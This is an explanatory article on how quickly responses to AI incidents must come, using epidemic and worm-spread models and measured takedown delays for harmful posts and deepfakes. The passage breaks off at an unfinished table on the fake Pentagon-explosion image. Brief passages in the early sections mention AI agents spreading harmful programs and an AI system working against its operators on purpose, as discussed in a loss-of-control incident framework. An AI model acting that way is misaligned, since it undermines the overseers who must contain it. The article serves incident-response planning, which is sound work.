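# How fast must the response to an AI incident be, given how fast the harm spreads?

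## What decides how fast a response must be?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system, its output or its stolen files cause or nearly cause harm. A chatbot may give thousands of people the same wrong medical advice. A fabricated video may circulate in the last days of an election, or an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks through other software) may copy a harmful program from machine to machine. Someone may steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Somebody then has to notice the harm, decide how to respond, and act.

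Containment means stopping a harm from spreading further. It loses its value within minutes in some cases and over months in others, depending on how the harm spreads. Repairing the damage already done keeps much of its value even when it comes late. For example, a company can still compensate a victim a year afterwards.

Most of the theory comes from outside AI. Epidemiologists worked out how quickly health services must isolate patients to stop an outbreak, computer-security researchers applied the same equations to self-spreading programs, and car engineers have a standard term for the time available for a vehicle to react to its own faults. The same calculations apply to AI incidents when the pattern of spread is the same.

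A response must come within the tolerable delay, the longest response time that still keeps a harm below a stated limit. This delay can't be calculated until somebody states the limit. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026) make this point about epidemics in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*. "Under control" may mean that nobody in a given area passes on the disease, that each case causes fewer than one new case, or that severe cases stay below some number, and an outbreak can meet one of these definitions but not another. A company that wants no copy of a stolen file to exist anywhere needs a much faster response than one that will accept trouble on 1% of its customers' machines.

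### From the start of a harm to its containment

Response time runs from the start of a harm until containment takes effect. It is the sum of detection time (until a person or monitoring system detects the harm), decision time (until someone with the authority to act chooses a measure) and action time (until the measure takes effect).

Manuals divide incident response into slightly different stages. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides the handling of a computer-security incident into detecting, responding and recovering. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adds a verification step after detection and splits the response into containment and then removal of the threat, because the threat becomes active again if containment is lifted too early. Investigation comes later still. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a classification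 of how organisations have reacted to real incidents, treats it separately from containment and gives the example of Microsoft, whose AI researchers had accidentally left internal data open to outsiders. To stop further access, Microsoft had to cancel the token that gave access to the data. Its staff also examined what harm the exposure might have done.

Published figures for "response time" need careful reading because the phrase covers different spans of time. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) uses it for the time between an attack and the first response, and counts the time spent carrying out the defenders' measures as recovery. *AIR* (2026), which describes a system for handling incidents while an AI agent is running, uses it only for the action stage. Its first measurement, "check time", starts when a rule fires, so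 any harm before that is not measured.

The choice of starting point matters most in law. Most legal deadlines start when a company receives notice of a harm, through a report or an order. A hypothetical day shows the difference this makes.

| Time | Event | Since the harm began | Since notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | A faulty update begins to give users dangerous answers | 0 h | – |
| 15:00 | A user's report reaches the company | 6 h | 0 h |
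| 16:00 | Staff reproduce the fault | 7 h | 1 h |
| 17:00 | A manager orders the update withdrawn | 8 h | 2 h |
| 18:00 | The withdrawal reaches the last server | 9 h | 3 h |

Under a rule that allows four hours from notice, the company finishes with an hour to spare, even though its response time is nine hours. If the user had written a day later, the company would still have finished three hours after notice, but its response time would have been 33 hours. A deadline that starts at notice limits the time for decision and action but not for detection, which took six of the nine hours in this case.

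Car engineers measure the time available for a response from the moment a fault occurs. The international standard ISO 26262 defines a "fault tolerant time interval", which Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, describe as the shortest span between a fault in an electronic system and a possible hazardous event. The car's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react to it within that span. This interval is very close to a tolerable delay and has the same weakness, which is that its end point is hard to fix. Jones and colleagues observe that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but current practice leaves the onset of the hazard to subjective judgement. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, computed from factors such as distance, speed and visibility, with a threshold that engineers set beforehand.

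In epidemics, too, the response can start after the harm has begun to spread. *Containment, Contact Tracing and Asymptomatic Transmission of Novel Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)* models outbreaks in which people infect others before they feel ill. However quickly a health service isolates patients once they show symptoms, it prevents only the infections they would have caused after the symptoms began.

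When the tolerable delay is very short, the decision stage is the obvious one to cut. Gruetzemacher proposes circuit-breakers for accidents in which many AI systems interact faster than people can follow. These are automatic stops, installed in advance and modelled on trading halts at stock exchanges and emergency shutdowns in nuclear reactors. People still make the decision, but months earlier, when they choose the level at which the breaker trips. For an AI system that works against its operators on purpose, Gruetzemacher prefers deliberate, authorised escalation, which still requires time for a decision. The framework does not cover detection, but a circuit-breaker saves time only if something triggers it.

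### Four patterns of harm

When harm spreads like an infection, each affected machine or account affects others. The harm per hour is then proportional to the harm so far, so each hour of delay multiplies the total.

Most online posts draw reactions mainly while they are new. Researchers summarise this with a post's half-life, the time it takes to draw half of the direct reactions it will ever get. Delay therefore matters most just after a post appears and hardly matters once attention has faded, because little harm is left to prevent.

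A faulty service causes harm at a steady rate, so each hour of delay adds as much harm as the one before. If a hosted model (one that runs on its provider's own or rented computers) gives a wrong drug dose to 200 users an hour, it gives 200 × D wrong doses in D hours, and a limit of 1,000 leaves five hours to respond. The provider also has an advantage that is missing in other kinds of incident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that whoever hosts a closed model can roll out a fix to all its users.

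If a leaked file is taken down before anyone copies it, its owner loses nothing, but taking it down after the first copy recovers nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that existing copies of publicly downloadable model weights cannot all be withdrawn, because people may have saved the model locally or uploaded it elsewhere. The limit in this case is the probability of a first copy that the owner is willing to accept, rather than an amount of harm.

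Real incidents move between patterns. A model leak is an irreversible loss on the day it happens, but if someone then uses the model to build a self-spreading program, the harm grows as each case causes more. A post spreads like an infection until people tire of resharing it. The tolerable delay for the whole incident is the shortest one among the stages at which the responder can still act.

### How much time growth leaves

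Take a fixed population of vulnerable machines and let i be the share already affected. Let b be the rate at which one affected machine would affect others if all the others were still vulnerable. Some of its attempts hit machines that already have the problem and so change nothing; only a fraction 1 − i succeeds. The share therefore grows at the rate

di/dt = b·i·(1 − i).

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) applied this standard equation from epidemiology to programs that spread themselves across the internet. Its solution is the S-shaped logistic curve, which grows almost exponentially at first, then slows as fewer machines are left to affect.

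The quickest way to the tolerable delay is to follow the odds, i/(1 − i), in place of the share. Dividing both sides of the equation by i(1 − i) shows that the logarithm of the odds rises by exactly b per unit of time. Starting from a share i₀, the odds after time t are e^(bt) times what they were. Set them equal to the odds at the limit f, and solve for t:

t = (1/b) · ln[ f(1 − i₀) / (i₀(1 − f)) ].

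Suppose an incident starts on one machine in 100,000, the owner wants to limit it to 1% of machines, and the number of affected machines doubles every hour while it is small. The doubling time is ln 2 / b, so b is 0.693 per hour. The fraction inside the brackets is about 1,010 and its logarithm is 6.92, so t is just under ten hours.

The ten hours must cover detection, decision and action. If the owner's monitoring raises the alarm only when 0.1% of the machines are affected, the same formula with i₀ = 0.001 gives 3.3 hours for decision and action, so detection has taken two thirds of the time. There is little to notice for most of the detection period, because 0.1% is only a hundred machines.

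Raising the limit from 1% to 10% of machines allows ten times the harm but adds only three and a half hours to the time available. If containment takes effect two hours late, nearly 4% of the machines are affected instead of 1%. Perhaps the most practical use of the formula is to work backwards from the response time to the point at which the alarm must go off. An owner who knows that decision and action together take five hours can calculate that the alarm must go off when about 0.03% of machines are affected, or 31 in 100,000. If the monitoring cannot detect an incident that small, the 1% limit cannot be met. Thompson and colleagues give the same advice for hospitals in a fast epidemic, where keeping admissions under a threshold means acting well before they reach it.

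The model assumes that every affected machine can reach every other equally easily. Moore and colleagues note that many programs search nearby machines first, and they account for this by adjusting b. That is reasonable for estimating speed, but a single b cannot represent a harm that spreads quickly within one company and then stalls before reaching others.

### Isolating cases one by one

The calculation so far is based on a measure that stops all spread at once, such as a filter that detects the harmful program wherever it appears. Often the responder has no such filter and a different test applies, because they must deal with cases one at a time, for example by disconnecting a machine or suspending an account.

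Suppose the responder isolates each case a time D after it began. While almost everyone is still vulnerable, a case causes b new cases an hour, hence bD new cases before its isolation. If bD is above one, every generation of cases is larger than the last. If it is below one, the chain dies out. The delay must therefore satisfy

D < 1/b.

With a doubling time of one hour, the limit on response time, 1/b, is about 87 minutes. This limit applies to every case, and a fast response to one doesn't make up for generally slow responses to the rest. Moore and colleagues simulated the Code Red worm, a self-spreading program from 2001, and found that isolation worked completely up to a threshold of this kind and failed abruptly beyond it.

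| Doubling time | From 1 in 100,000 to 1% | From an alarm at 0.1% to 1% | Longest delay per case, if isolating singly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 h 40 min | 33 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 1 hour | 10 hours | 3.3 hours | 87 minutes |
| 1 day | 10 days | 3.3 days | 35 hours |

Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) give a more general form of the condition in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*. It uses the reproduction number R₀, the average number of new cases that one case causes when nobody intervenes, and θ, the share of those new cases that arise before isolation. Isolation alone can end an outbreak if θ < 1/R₀, meaning that each case causes fewer than one new case, on average, before it is isolated. For a case that would spread evenly over L hours, R₀ is bL and θ is D/L, so their product is again bD. The general form also covers cases that spread unevenly,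 as most real cases do. SARS patients became most infectious days after they fell ill, which gave hospitals time to act, and Fraser and colleagues think this is part of the reason isolation worked in 2003. They expected influenza to be very difficult to control this way because people pass it on before they have symptoms. Any delay between symptoms and isolation increases θ.

R₀ measures how strongly a harm spreads but has no unit of time. Fraser and colleagues give the doubling time as roughly ln 2 · T/(R₀ − 1), where T is the average interval between one case and the cases it causes. For a harm with R₀ = 3, cases double about every 21 minutes if T is one hour and about every eight hours if T is one day. Either way, the responder must prevent more than two thirds of the onward spread to stop the growth, and a team that manages this easily for the slower harm may be unable to do so for the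 faster one.

A delay just under the threshold can still allow many cases. If each case causes m others before isolation, with m below one, one starting case leads to an average total of 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m) cases. In the example with hourly doubling, a delay of 43 minutes gives m = 0.5 and an average of two cases. A delay of 78 minutes gives m = 0.9 and an average of ten, with a standard deviation of 30, so some outbreaks will be far larger than ten. A delay somewhat over the threshold doesn't stop the spread, but it still slows it. Isolating every case after two hours lengthens the doubling time from one hour to two, which may give someone enough time to build the filter.

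### The chance that nobody has copied a file

A one-way loss calls for a different calculation, since a single event decides it. Suppose people find and copy an exposed file at random, at an average rate of k copies an hour. Cut the exposure time D into n short slices. The chance of a copy in any one slice is about kD/n, and the chance of getting through all n slices without a copy is (1 − kD/n)ⁿ. As the slices shrink this becomes

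P(no copy after time D) = e^(−kD).

An owner who accepts a risk p of at least one copy can therefore take at most D = −ln(1 − p)/k to respond. If k is one copy an hour and the accepted risk is 5%, D is 0.051 hours, or about three minutes.

The average wait for the first copy overstates how long the owner can safely take to respond. If the file is copied once an hour on average, the average wait is an hour, but the chance that somebody has a copy passes 50% after 42 minutes and reaches 63% after an hour. To keep that chance to 1%, the owner has to act within 36 seconds.

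Human response times are far slower than this. *AIR* notes that detecting and containing a security breach often takes days to months. Suppose an owner can respond in one day, which would be good by that standard, and still wants the risk under 5%. Then k must be no higher than about one copy in twenty days. The owner has to meet that limit before the incident, by making the file hard enough to find and slow enough to download.

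The formula's weakest assumption is that k is constant. An exposed link may sit unnoticed for hours and then appear on a popular forum, and a public warning from the owner could also raise the rate of copying. When the rate changes, kD is replaced by the sum of the rate over time. If the rate is one copy a day for the first ten hours and one copy an hour after that, the quiet period alone carries a 34% risk. An owner whose limit was 5% would have exceeded it before the link reached the forum.

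### When coverage matters more than speed

Real measures reach only some of the routes by which a harm spreads, unlike the measures considered so far, which worked perfectly once they took effect. A platform can remove a video from its own site but not from private messages, and a filter protects only the networks that install it. A measure's coverage is the share of routes that it reaches.

Fraser and colleagues account for incomplete coverage in their condition. If isolation reaches a share c of cases, the reproduction number falls from R₀ to R₀(1 − c + cθ), where θ is the share of spread that comes before isolation. The result has to be below one. If R₀ is again 3, the responder succeeds with full coverage as long as θ is less than a third. The limit on θ falls to 26% with 90% coverage and to 11% with 75%. With 60% coverage, even instant isolation leaves each case causing 1.2 others, so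 the outbreak grows. No response is fast enough if coverage is below 1 − 1/R₀, which is two thirds in this example.

If a filter blocks a share c of routes at once, growth continues at the rate b(1 − c). In the earlier example, the harm starts on one machine in 100,000 and doubles every hour. Suppose one response blocks 90% of routes after five hours. Cases then double every ten hours, and the harm reaches 1% of machines about 55 hours after it began. A second response takes eight hours but blocks 99% of routes, so cases then double every hundred hours and the harm reaches 1% after about eight and a half days. The number of affected machines grows eightfold during the three extra hours of preparation, but the harm still reaches 1% more than six days later than it would with the first response.

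Moore and colleagues showed how severe this can be by simulating filters on a map of the real internet. Filters at the 100 best-connected network operators covered 99.7% of the paths between networks and 98.9% of those between individual machines. A program that sent 60 or more probes a second still reached 10% of the vulnerable machines within a day, whatever the reaction time, even below one second. Where the filters were placed mattered more than how many there were. Filters at the borders of customer networks in half of the internet's networks, more than 5,000 of them, did worse than filters at those 100 operators, because traffic between other networks passes through the large operators. The simulations used the internet of 2001, so the percentages will not carry over to present networks, but the mechanism does not depend on them.

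It is often hard to respond quickly and also cover every route by which the harm spreads. One company can act alone on its own systems within minutes, but covering the other routes means persuading other companies or countries, which adds to decision time.

### Why the average outbreak is a poor guide

The logistic formula describes an average outbreak. An individual outbreak begins with a handful of cases, and whether the first of them leads to another after five minutes or after two hours is luck. This early luck has a lasting effect, even as the numbers grow. *Computation of random time-shift distributions for stochastic population models* (Morris, Maclean and Black, 2023) builds on earlier theory to show how to calculate that effect. Once an outbreak is large, it follows the average curve closely, but the whole curve is shifted earlier or later by a random amount, (1/b)·ln(W/W̄), where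 W is the multiplier resulting from the outbreak's early luck and W̄ is the average multiplier.

In the simplest case, with one starting machine and no recoveries, the multiplier follows an exponential distribution with an average of one. The chance that it is three or more is e^(−3), or about one in twenty. An outbreak with a multiplier of three runs about 1.6 doubling times ahead of the average. In the example with hourly doubling, it reaches the 1% limit after 8.4 hours instead of ten, so a response time of nine and a half hours, which is safe on average, is too slow. Chance matters less if the outbreak starts on ten machines at once, when about one outbreak in twenty has a multiplier of 1.6 or more.

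Where cases can also recover, or owners clean their machines, many outbreaks die out without any intervention. In the example that Morris and colleagues use to demonstrate the method, slightly more than half do. Those that survive are on average about twice the size that the overall average predicts, and nearly one in four is at least three times that size. Only survivors grow large enough for anyone to notice, so a responder who plans with the overall average will prepare for a milder outbreak than the one they face. Thompson and colleagues also warn against misreading past successes, because an outbreak that faded by chance can look the same afterwards as one that somebody brought under control.

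Moore and colleagues simulated one self-spreading program 100 times. After four hours, it had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, and 95 of the runs stayed under 80%. They judged that a defence designed for the average would fail regularly, so they based the rest of their results on the higher figure, the 95th percentile.

How much this luck matters to a responder depends on what triggers the alarm. An alarm set to sound at a known size, say 100 affected machines, sounds earlier in a fast outbreak and later in a slow one. By then most of the luck has already played out, so the 3.3 hours from 0.1% to 1% holds fairly well for both. A review every eight hours doesn't adjust to the outbreak's speed. In the one outbreak in twenty that luck speeds up most, a review that would otherwise have found about 250 affected machines finds 750 or more, and the time left before the limit falls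 from two hours to less than half an hour.

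## How soon must harmful posts and deepfakes be removed?

How soon a harmful post or deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or recording made with AI) must be removed depends on how quickly people stop paying attention to it. On some platforms a post gets most of its attention within a few hours, while on others people keep finding it for months.

### How fast attention fades

Scott Graffius, a consultant, publishes a yearly list of half-lives that academic papers also cite. *Lifespan (Half-Life) of Social Media Posts* (Graffius, 2026) draws on 5.6 million posts but describes the data and method only in general terms. Some entries are hard to interpret. For example, TikTok's half-life is listed as zero minutes, except for unusually compelling videos and ones that feature celebrities, which can go viral and stay visible for much longer.

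Academic researchers have measured more openly how quickly posts gain attention on two platforms. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) used the view counts that Twitter (now X) had just begun to publish. The researchers recorded the views of about 5,000 tweets a thousand times over eleven hours, and once more after a day. The median tweet had half of its first-day views after 79.5 minutes. *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) tracked news providers' public posts on Facebook. The median post took three hours to collect half of its likes, shares and comments, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research*.

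| Platform | Graffius, 2023 edition | Graffius, 2026 edition | Academic measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (Twitter) | 24 minutes | 52 minutes | 80 minutes (views) |
| Facebook | 105 minutes | 86 minutes | 3 hours (likes, shares, comments) |
| Reddit | – | 2.5 hours | – |
| Instagram | 20 hours | 18 hours | – |
| YouTube | 8.8 days | 10.6 days | – |
| Pinterest | 3.75 months | 4 months | – |

Estimates of a post's half-life on a single platform differ by a factor of two or three, partly because they count different reactions. Half-lives differ far more between platforms. A moderator who takes a day to remove a YouTube video acts well before its half-life, but for a post on X, a day is more than twenty half-lives.

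A half-life doesn't measure how many reactions arrive long after the halfway point, which matters just as much for late removal. Two posts can both draw half of their reactions in the first hour, yet one may stop drawing reactions by the evening while the other attracts a few readers every day for weeks.

### A model of late removal

Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, calculated what a removal delay achieves when both the early burst and the later reactions count. They treat an online discussion as a self-exciting process, in which each post raises the rate at which new posts appear. At time t the rate is

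λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ).

Here μ is the rate at which people start posting for reasons of their own, and the sum runs over all earlier posts, each made at some time tᵢ. The function φ gives the extra posts per minute that a post of a certain age prompts. Schneider and Rizoiu assume that it falls as a power of the post's age s:

φ(s) = k · (s + c)^−(1+a).

The factor k is larger for a more engaging post or an author with more followers. In this formula, c is a short delay before users start to react (not coverage), and a sets how fast they forget the post.

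Adding up φ over all time gives the potential harm, n\*, which is the average number of further harmful posts that one harmful post directly prompts if nobody removes it. It is therefore a reproduction number. Schneider and Rizoiu assume it is below one because discussions on social media eventually die out. One harmful post then leads to an average of 1/(1 − n\*) posts in total, including itself.

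Now suppose that the platform removes every harmful post at a time Δ after its publication. Each post prompts others only until then, so the number of its direct offspring falls to

n\*Δ = n\* · [1 − (c/(c + Δ))^a].

The total becomes 1/(1 − n\*Δ). Comparing the two totals gives the harm reduction, the share of harmful posts that removal avoids:

1 − (1 − n\*)/(1 − n\*Δ) = (n\* − n\*Δ)/(1 − n\*Δ).

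Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to tweets from the second half of 2022. One set contained 479,051 tweets with the hashtag #climatescam, which people who deny climate change often use. Its median potential harm was 0.75 and its median half-life was 7.48 minutes. The half-life equals c(2^(1/a) − 1), and they set c to 30 seconds, so a is 0.25.

After 24 hours, or 1,440 minutes, the share of direct reactions still to come is (0.5/1,440.5)^0.25, or about 14%. Removal at that point cuts the offspring per post from 0.75 to 0.65, which reduces the average total by 29%, from 4 posts to 2.84. The table repeats the calculation for other delays, and its last column shows the results if reactions halved every 7.48 minutes instead.

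| Removal after | Direct reactions still to come | Average total of harmful posts | Harm avoided | Harm avoided if reactions fade exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 100% | 1.0 | 75% | 75% |
| 7.5 minutes | 50% | 1.6 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 hour | 30% | 2.1 | 47% | 1% |
| 24 hours | 14% | 2.8 | 29% | 0% |
| 48 hours | 11% | 3.0 | 26% | 0% |
| 7 days | 8% | 3.2 | 20% | 0% |

Even immediate removal prevents only 75% of the harm, because the formula also counts the first post, which already exists. If only the later posts it triggers count as avoidable harm, removal after 24 hours prevents 39% of them.

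The second set, 278,899 tweets with #americafirst or a close variant, had a lower potential harm of 0.44 and a longer half-life of about 14 minutes. Removing these tweets after a day avoids 13% of the harm. The platform would have to act within 2.2 hours to avoid 20%, compared with about a week for #climatescam.

The more contagious topic allows more time because a chain with n\* close to one is long, and a small cut in the number of offspring shortens it a great deal. For posts that fade as fast as those on #climatescam, removal after 24 hours avoids 6% of the harm when n\* is 0.3 and 72% when it is 0.95. Schneider and Rizoiu therefore suggest that people who report harmful content look first for posts with a potential harm above 0.8. Their result doesn't apply to harms in which each case causes more than one other, where faster growth leaves less time.

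One weakness of the fit is that Schneider and Rizoiu used all tweets with the two hashtags and assumed that harmful ones spread like the rest.

### Why a day's delay can still be worth something

The 29% figure depends on reactions fading slowly. When a is 0.25, a post must become about sixteen times older before the share of reactions still to come halves. Half of the reactions are still to come after seven and a half minutes, a quarter after two hours and an eighth after 34 hours. If reactions faded exponentially, the share would halve every seven and a half minutes, and a moderator who removed the post after an hour would prevent almost none of them.

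Real posts do seem to fade slowly, at least at first. Pfeffer and colleagues found that new views of a tweet decline roughly in proportion to one over its age. Between the first and the third day, 30% of tweets gained no views at all, another 36% gained up to a tenth, and the remaining third gained more than that. The #climatescam curve implies a gain of about 4% in direct reactions over those two days, which lies well within this range. (Views and replies aren't the same thing, and most of the tweets had a tiny audience.)

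Through Community Notes, volunteers on X write corrections to posts they consider misleading, and a correction appears under a post once raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023. They compared each of the 6,757 posts that received a note with a weighted mix of posts that had followed the same course until then but never received one. Notes that arrived in the first half-day roughly halved the reposts that followed, but they cut the total by only a quarter, because many reposts had come earlier. Dividing the cut in the total by the cut in later reposts implies that about half of all reposts were still to come when the note appeared.

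| Time until the note appeared | Cut in later reposts | Cut in all reposts | Reposts still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | about 2% |

Deleting these posts at the same moments would have prevented everything in the last column. If reactions faded exponentially with a half-life of 80 minutes, only 0.2% would be left after twelve hours, so the measured 28% is strong evidence for a slow tail during the first day. After two days, about 2% of reposts were still to come, while the fitted curve leaves 11% of direct reactions, which is evidence against the model. Some of that gap is an artefact, because Slaughter and colleagues counted only the 48 hours after each note. The four groups also contain different posts, and posts that get a note within hours probably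 differ from those that get one after days.

The result is also sensitive to the 30-second waiting time, which Schneider and Rizoiu chose rather than estimated. If the half-life stays at 7.48 minutes, removal after a day avoids 22% of the harm with a waiting time of one minute and 4% with five minutes. A new fit would also change the half-life, so these figures only show how much the result depends on the shape of the curve. The 29% is better read as a range from a few per cent to a third.

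In the model, the platform must also find and remove every harmful offspring post within 24 hours of that post's publication. If moderators remove the first post after a day but leave its offspring up, the harm avoided drops from 29% to 10%. Deleting a post usually also removes its simple reshares, but someone has to find the screenshots, rewritten versions and new uploads one by one.

The slow tail makes any particular deadline hard to defend. Shortening the deadline from 48 hours to 24 avoids another three percentage points of harm, and shortening it from 24 hours to one avoids another eighteen, but the curve has no clear break at 24 hours. These figures also count time from publication, so a legal deadline that starts at notice would avoid less harm than they suggest.

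### How long platforms take

Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, measured the full time from publication to removal. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms that restrict content to file a statement of reasons, which is stored in a public database. The researchers used about 512,000 statements from 2024 in which a platform expressly gave illegality as its reason. They left out X because its entries showed suspicious patterns.

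They then fitted an exponential curve to each platform's delays. The share of items still online after t days on this curve is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the mean delay. The last column below is calculated from the fitted curves.

| Platform | Statements | Mean delay | Removed within a day of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 15% |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 3% |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 1% |
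| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 0.7% |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 0.3% |

Truong and colleagues call their mean delays optimistic, because a minority of items stayed up much longer than the fitted curves predict. The platforms are also hard to compare, because copyright violations make up 92% of the YouTube statements, and a claim against a video posted years ago counts as a delay of years. For hate speech alone, YouTube's mean was 12 days, close to TikTok's 10. TikTok's means ranged from one day for child endangerment to 54 days for fraud, with six days for intimate images shared without consent. Platforms also label more than 99% of what they moderate as a breach of their own rules, whether or not it is illegal, so the sample covers a small and perhaps unusual part of their work.

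Most of the delay seems to come before anyone notifies the platform. For 2024, most platforms reported a median of less than 24 hours between notice and action. Earlier reports under German and Austrian law show platforms removing 80% of illegal content within 24 hours of notice. But the mean times from publication to action were weeks or months, so Truong and colleagues concluded that much illegal content circulates for a long time before anyone detects or reports it. The database doesn't record when platforms received notice, so they couldn't separate the delay before notice from the delay after it for individual posts. If they are right, a stricter removal deadline would shorten the time after notice, which is the smaller part of the delay.

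Notice doesn't always bring a fast decision. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li Qiwei and colleagues (2024) uploaded 50 AI-generated nude images to X and reported half as copyright infringements and half under X's policy against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours. It removed none of the others during three weeks of observation (Berkman Klein Center, 2024). The platform and the kind of image were the same, so the difference lay in the type of complaint, since only the copyright complaints were backed by a statute rather than just company policy. Since May 2026, US law has also required platforms to act on valid reports of such images within 48 hours (Hindi, 2026). Repeating the audit could show whether that has closed the gap.

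Edelson and colleagues measured the effect of removal more directly, using a measure they call prevented dissemination. They trained a model to predict a post's total engagement, then compared that prediction with the engagement each removed post had drawn before removal. Their data covered 2.6 million Facebook posts in English, Ukrainian and Russian from the summer of 2023. Removals prevented 24–30% of the predicted engagement, so about three quarters of it had already happened.

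That figure resembles the 29% in Schneider and Rizoiu's model, but the two measure different things. Edelson and colleagues counted likes, shares and comments on the removed post itself, however long Facebook took to remove it, and ignored any further posts it prompted. Northeastern University reports that most of the removed posts were spam, which may hold attention differently from a deepfake. Edelson and colleagues also found that the top 1% of English posts drew 58% of all engagement. A platform could therefore prevent much more harm with the same staff and the same average delay by reviewing the fastest-growing posts first.

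### What faster removal would achieve

To estimate the effect of other delays, Truong and colleagues simulated a network of 10,006 users joined by 1.8 million follower links, taken from Twitter data. At each step, a user may write a message, reshare one from their feed or do nothing. Users are more likely to reshare messages that are recent, popular and appealing. About 1% of messages are illegal. The platform deletes each illegal message from every feed after a random delay, whose mean the researchers choose. They ran each setting 70 times and compared the results with 70 runs without removal.

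Removing illegal content after a mean delay of less than nine hours cut its share of users' feeds, its views and the number of users it reached by at least 95%. With a mean delay of one day, removal cut views and reach by only about 60%. The effect on feeds shrank steadily as delays grew and became negligible beyond 46 days. These results suggest that removal after the delays measured on Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube prevented practically no spread.

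These times are means, so they are much looser than deadlines of the same length. If delays are exponentially distributed with a mean of one day, 37% of items stay up longer than a day and 5% longer than three days. To remove 95% of items within 24 hours, a platform needs a mean of eight hours. The nine-hour result is therefore close to the mean that a 24-hour limit would produce if it started at publication and platforms met it for 95% of posts.

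Truong and colleagues write that removal failed to reduce exposure, while Schneider and Rizoiu conclude that removal within 24 hours works even on Twitter. These findings seem to conflict largely because the studies tested different delays. Schneider and Rizoiu tested a hypothetical rule under which every harmful post is removed a day after publication. (They took 24 hours to be the EU limit, although the Digital Services Act sets no fixed number of hours.) Truong and colleagues tested platforms' actual delays, which ranged from six days to most of a year. For a one-day delay, Truong and colleagues' results are more hopeful, with 60% less exposure, compared with 29% fewer harmful posts in Schneider and Rizoiu's study.

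Comparing a mean delay with a fixed one explains only part of the remaining difference at one day. Using random delays with a mean of 24 hours in Schneider and Rizoiu's formula raises the harm avoided from 29% to 33%. The rest of the difference is probably due to what each model counts. Schneider and Rizoiu include the first post in the total, so even immediate removal can avoid at most 75% of the harm for #climatescam, and half of all direct reactions arrive in the first seven and a half minutes. In the simulation, posts circulate for longer, so there is more harm left to prevent after a day.

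Schneider and Rizoiu's curve and the simulation disagree about very late removal. At 46 days, the curve still gives a harm reduction of 14%, while the simulation shows none. The Community Notes data favour the simulation, because so few reposts came after two days. On a fast platform, deleting a post months later rarely limits its spread, although old posts sometimes revive. A platform may still have other good reasons to delete an illegal image that late, such as the wishes of the person in it.

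The simulation treats illegal posts as exactly as appealing as legal ones. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that if illegal posts are more engaging, removal delays would do more damage than they estimate. The simulation also leaves out posts that a platform recommends from accounts a user doesn't follow. Truong and colleagues don't call for strict deadlines, because hurried reviewers remove lawful posts too.

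### Whether AI-generated posts spread differently

Nearly all of these measurements mix AI-generated posts with others. If AI-generated posts spread faster, or people took longer to recognise them, the tolerable delay would be shorter for them than for posts in general.

AI-generated misleading posts appear to spread somewhat further than other misleading posts. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) examined 82,076 posts on X that had received a helpful Community Note between January 2023 and January 2025. The notes identified 6,024 of them as AI-generated. After adjusting for topic, tone, type of media and the author's following, the AI-generated posts drew 15.9% more reposts and 12.3% more views than the others. They came from smaller accounts on average, so a platform that watches mainly its largest accounts would miss many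 of them. A language model also rated them less believable and less harmful, which suggests that people share some of them because they are amusing.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) examined more than 150,000 pairs of notes and posts with images or videos. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among the most popular 1% of posts as among all posts in the collection, and AI-generated videos were 1.25 times as common. The median AI-generated video received its first proposed note after 11.3 hours, compared with 9.1 hours for a real video with a false caption. Once someone had proposed a note, raters agreed more often for AI-generated videos than for other videos.

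In Schneider and Rizoiu's model for #climatescam, removal after 9.1 hours avoids 34% of the harm and removal after 11.3 hours avoids 33%, so taking two more hours to detect a post makes little difference at this stage. The same delay would allow far more harm at the beginning. Neither study measured how AI-generated posts spread in their first minutes.

AI images alone attracted little interest on Reddit. In *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025) grouped 5,660 posts from five communities into about 1,800 chains of posts that shared an image or a link. Posts with AI-generated images but no misinformation had an average vote score of about 1,800, compared with 35,600 for misinformation without AI images. Chains that combined misinformation with AI images were the longest, averaging 27 posts, compared with fewer than three for misinformation alone. The researchers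 used software to apply both labels, and its misinformation labels matched their own in only about 80% of the posts they checked, so the averages could change with better labels.

Together, the studies give no reason to set a separate deadline for AI-generated posts. A 16% difference in reposts is small compared with the difference between removing a post after an hour and after a day.

### A harm that took four minutes

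On 22 May 2023, a picture of black smoke beside a large building spread on Twitter with the claim that there had been an explosion near the Pentagon. The picture was fake and probably AI-generated. According to The New Arab, the earliest tweet that the news agency AFP could find came from an account that promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory, but the picture's origin remained unknown.

| Eastern time | Event |
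|---|---|
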